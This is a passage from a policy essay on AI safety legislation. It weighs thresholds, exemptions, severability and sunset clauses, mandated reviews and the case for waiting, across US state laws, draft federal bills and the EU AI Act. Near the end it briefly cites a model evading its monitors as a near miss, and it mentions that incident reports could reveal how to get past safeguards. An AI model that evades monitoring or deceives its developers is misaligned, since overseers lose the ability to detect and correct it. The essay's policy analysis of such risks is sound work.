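California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier", and the legislature then decides. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The July FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the thresholds by regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them, and the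 Canary Institute asked for the opposite arrangement.

The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can change that threshold without new legislation and can also designate models below it. This makes the law easier to keep current, but it also gives officials more power to extend it and makes it harder for small developers to know in advance whether they will be covered.

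New York's original bill had another way to cover efficient models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, as well as some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The final law dropped the distillation rule and instead applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

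A revenue test protects startups but can miss a well-funded lab that sells nothing. The July FRONTIER Act partly addressed this with a second tier that would cover a company that had spent $1 billion on development over three years, but only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue.

### Exemptions in the text or on request

Every three years, officials can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. These exemptions can respond to new products, but people risk liability until officials act, and officials can later take the exemptions away. An exemption written into a statute lasts until the legislature changes it, but it helps only if the drafters knew who would need it.

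New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The exemption would not cover a Massachusetts university that operated a frontier model in New York, or an independent nonprofit laboratory. This matters little now because few universities could afford a model above the threshold. A more useful exception, which all three states wrote into their definitions of deployment, lets a developer give outsiders a model mainly for evaluation without first publishing a report.

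None of the three laws protects an outsider who tests a model without the developer's permission. The Copyright Office left the same gap in 2024 when it recommended against an exemption for AI researchers. The new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing safety risks, so they do not help a university researcher whose account a company has closed.

### Severability clauses

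A severability clause is an instruction to courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. This saves useful provisions and spares the legislature from starting again, but it can leave a law that the legislature would not have passed.

Political consultants challenged the federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. In 2020, the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption made the law unconstitutional. It relied on a severability clause from 1934 to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make the calls.

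California and New York put severability clauses in their AI laws, and Illinois has a general statute with the same effect. If a court struck down part of one of these laws, the rest should still work fairly well. For example, confidential incident reporting would still make sense even if the state could not force companies to publish safety plans.

The July FRONTIER Act carried a larger risk. It would have overridden state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and replaced them with federal duties. The Canary Institute warned that a court could strike down the federal duties and leave the ban on state laws standing. The institute blamed the lack of severability language, but an ordinary severability clause would have made that result more likely. The bill needed an inseverability clause, which would end the ban on state laws if a court struck down the federal duties.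 Hashim and colleagues report that by December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

### Sunset clauses

Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses for AI laws because a rule would then have to "earn renewal with evidence". But legislatures often renew temporary laws without much evidence.

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years, then put many of the same powers into a permanent law. In the United States, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

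The government used one of the remaining provisions to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The provision's 2015 sunset gave opponents a deadline, the leak gave them new evidence, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Earlier renewals had left the collection in place because most people, including many legislators, did not know about it.

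Good laws can also expire by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed during a government shutdown in October 2025, despite bipartisan support. Congress revived it briefly, but politics was still holding up a long-term renewal in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

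A sunset clause may also end a law before anyone can measure its effects. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years. According to a study for the Justice Department that year, it was still too early to judge the ban's effects firmly because so many older high-capacity magazines remained in circulation.

None of the three state AI laws expires. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a sunset in a draft called the Great American AI Act, but it applied only to the draft's ban on state laws about AI development, which would have ended after three years. A close precedent is the three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access that Congress passed in 1998. The time limit made that ban easier to pass, but Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

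The July FRONTIER Act set shorter time limits on emergency powers. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and would have needed a new finding to renew the final order. Requiring a new finding is a stronger check than automatic renewal, but presidents must also renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 ever since.

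### Reviews and access to data

A mandatory review requires someone to report on how a law is working, but the legislature can ignore the report or ask for the wrong one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and Congress largely disregarded this duty for more than forty years. The review in the 2018 sex-trafficking law did not cover the law's effect on sex workers' safety, which critics had warned about most.

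Dickinson and Frazier argue that a law should specify in advance who reviews it, what they measure, and which findings lead to revision or repeal. The state AI laws meet only the first condition. California's reviewers must look at the definitions, while the agencies under New York's law and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may recommend any changes. No law requires an agency to estimate costs or check whether companies have made their safety plans vaguer, and no finding triggers a legislative vote.

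Outside researchers will have trouble filling the gap. They cannot obtain incident reports through public-records requests, and the yearly summaries must be anonymous and combine the companies' data. The Canary Institute estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier would include about five companies. With so few, a summary vague enough to keep them anonymous may reveal almost nothing. Illinois's audits should help more, because companies must publish redacted copies of the auditors' reports.

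The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Companies have resisted sharing data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access. A similar right to request AI incident reports would need strict security, since a full report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers could study the reports in a secure government facility, as they already do with confidential tax and census records.

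Review bodies also need legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major attacks. The board published a respected report on a breach at Microsoft, but the department dissolved the board in January 2025 during another investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is established by statute and funded by Congress, and it has lasted about sixty years.

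### The case for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by waiting too long. They argue that nobody can predict how a new technology will develop, so early rules will contain mistakes. Companies then build their businesses around the rules and compliance specialists come to depend on them, which makes the mistakes hard to remove. One state's mistake can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants that were later linked to health risks.

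They would rely mainly on the common law, in which judges apply general ideas such as negligence to each new case. A court can hear a case about a chatbot that defames someone, or a robot that injures someone, without first defining AI. If a gap remains, they would accept a narrow, temporary statute that takes effect only once the government has the staff to enforce it.

ITIF adds that regulating social media early might not have helped, since people still disagree about what they want from it. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law after years of trying.

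Courts have had difficulty applying the common law to software, however. CSIS reported in 2023 that liability for software was still poorly defined after decades of litigation, largely because companies settle privately and limit their responsibility in user agreements. It quoted two legal scholars who knew of no court that had held insecure programming to be professional negligence. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt, and damages cannot make up for an incident that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible.

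Waiting can also entrench companies. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people know little about its effects then. By the time they understand the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive. For example, while regulators left YouTube alone, makers of children's videos came to depend on unlawful advertising. But regulation can also entrench large companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that small ones cannot.

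Whether to pass a law now or wait depends partly on what it costs. Suppose a licensing system costs $1 billion a year, and passing it now instead of in three years reduces the chance of a catastrophe during those years by half a percentage point. Passing it now is worth the extra $3 billion only if the catastrophe would do more than $600 billion of damage. For a disclosure law that costs a hundredth as much and is a tenth as effective, the threshold is $60 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but cheap rules that produce information are easier to justify under such uncertainty.

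Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as this kind of compromise, one that starts with transparency and builds evidence for later regulation. This depends on having time to use the evidence. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. At the assumed threefold rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold during the delay. But the government would need some of that time to hire experts, since a testing requirement is of little use if no one can judge the results.

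### From speech and copyright to catastrophic risk

Some lessons from earlier laws should apply to catastrophic risk with little change. One is that companies will avoid learning facts that make them liable, whether the facts concern a user's age or a model's behavior.

AI developers have a stronger reason than social networks to resist unnecessary caution. When a social network deletes a lawful post, most of the loss falls on the person who wrote it, but a developer that delays a dangerous model loses revenue, and its users go without a useful product for a while. Courts blocked several of the worst speech laws before they took effect. They might also strike down a duty to publish an AI safety plan, but the First Amendment offers much less protection against a requirement to secure a model or test whether it can help with weapons.

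Encryption is a closer comparison for AI than pornography or piracy, because officials claimed to be preventing grave harm and could not reveal all their evidence. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Its deadlines, grounds for refusal and appeal rights would largely determine whether it repeats the experience of the 1990s encryption export licenses. The July FRONTIER Act included several such safeguards for its emergency orders. The Secretary would have had to justify an order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could have gone to court.

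The greatest difference between internet laws and laws against AI catastrophes is how easily their effects can be measured. Researchers could measure a change in children's videos or adult website traffic because millions of people used those services. A law against catastrophes may prevent them without leaving evidence that it did, or fail for years without anyone noticing. If a sunset clause required proof that the law had prevented a disaster, Congress could let a good law expire. Reviewers would have to rely on near misses, such as a model that evaded its monitors but did no damage. The state laws require companies to report such deception only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so much of the most useful evidence may stay inside the companies.
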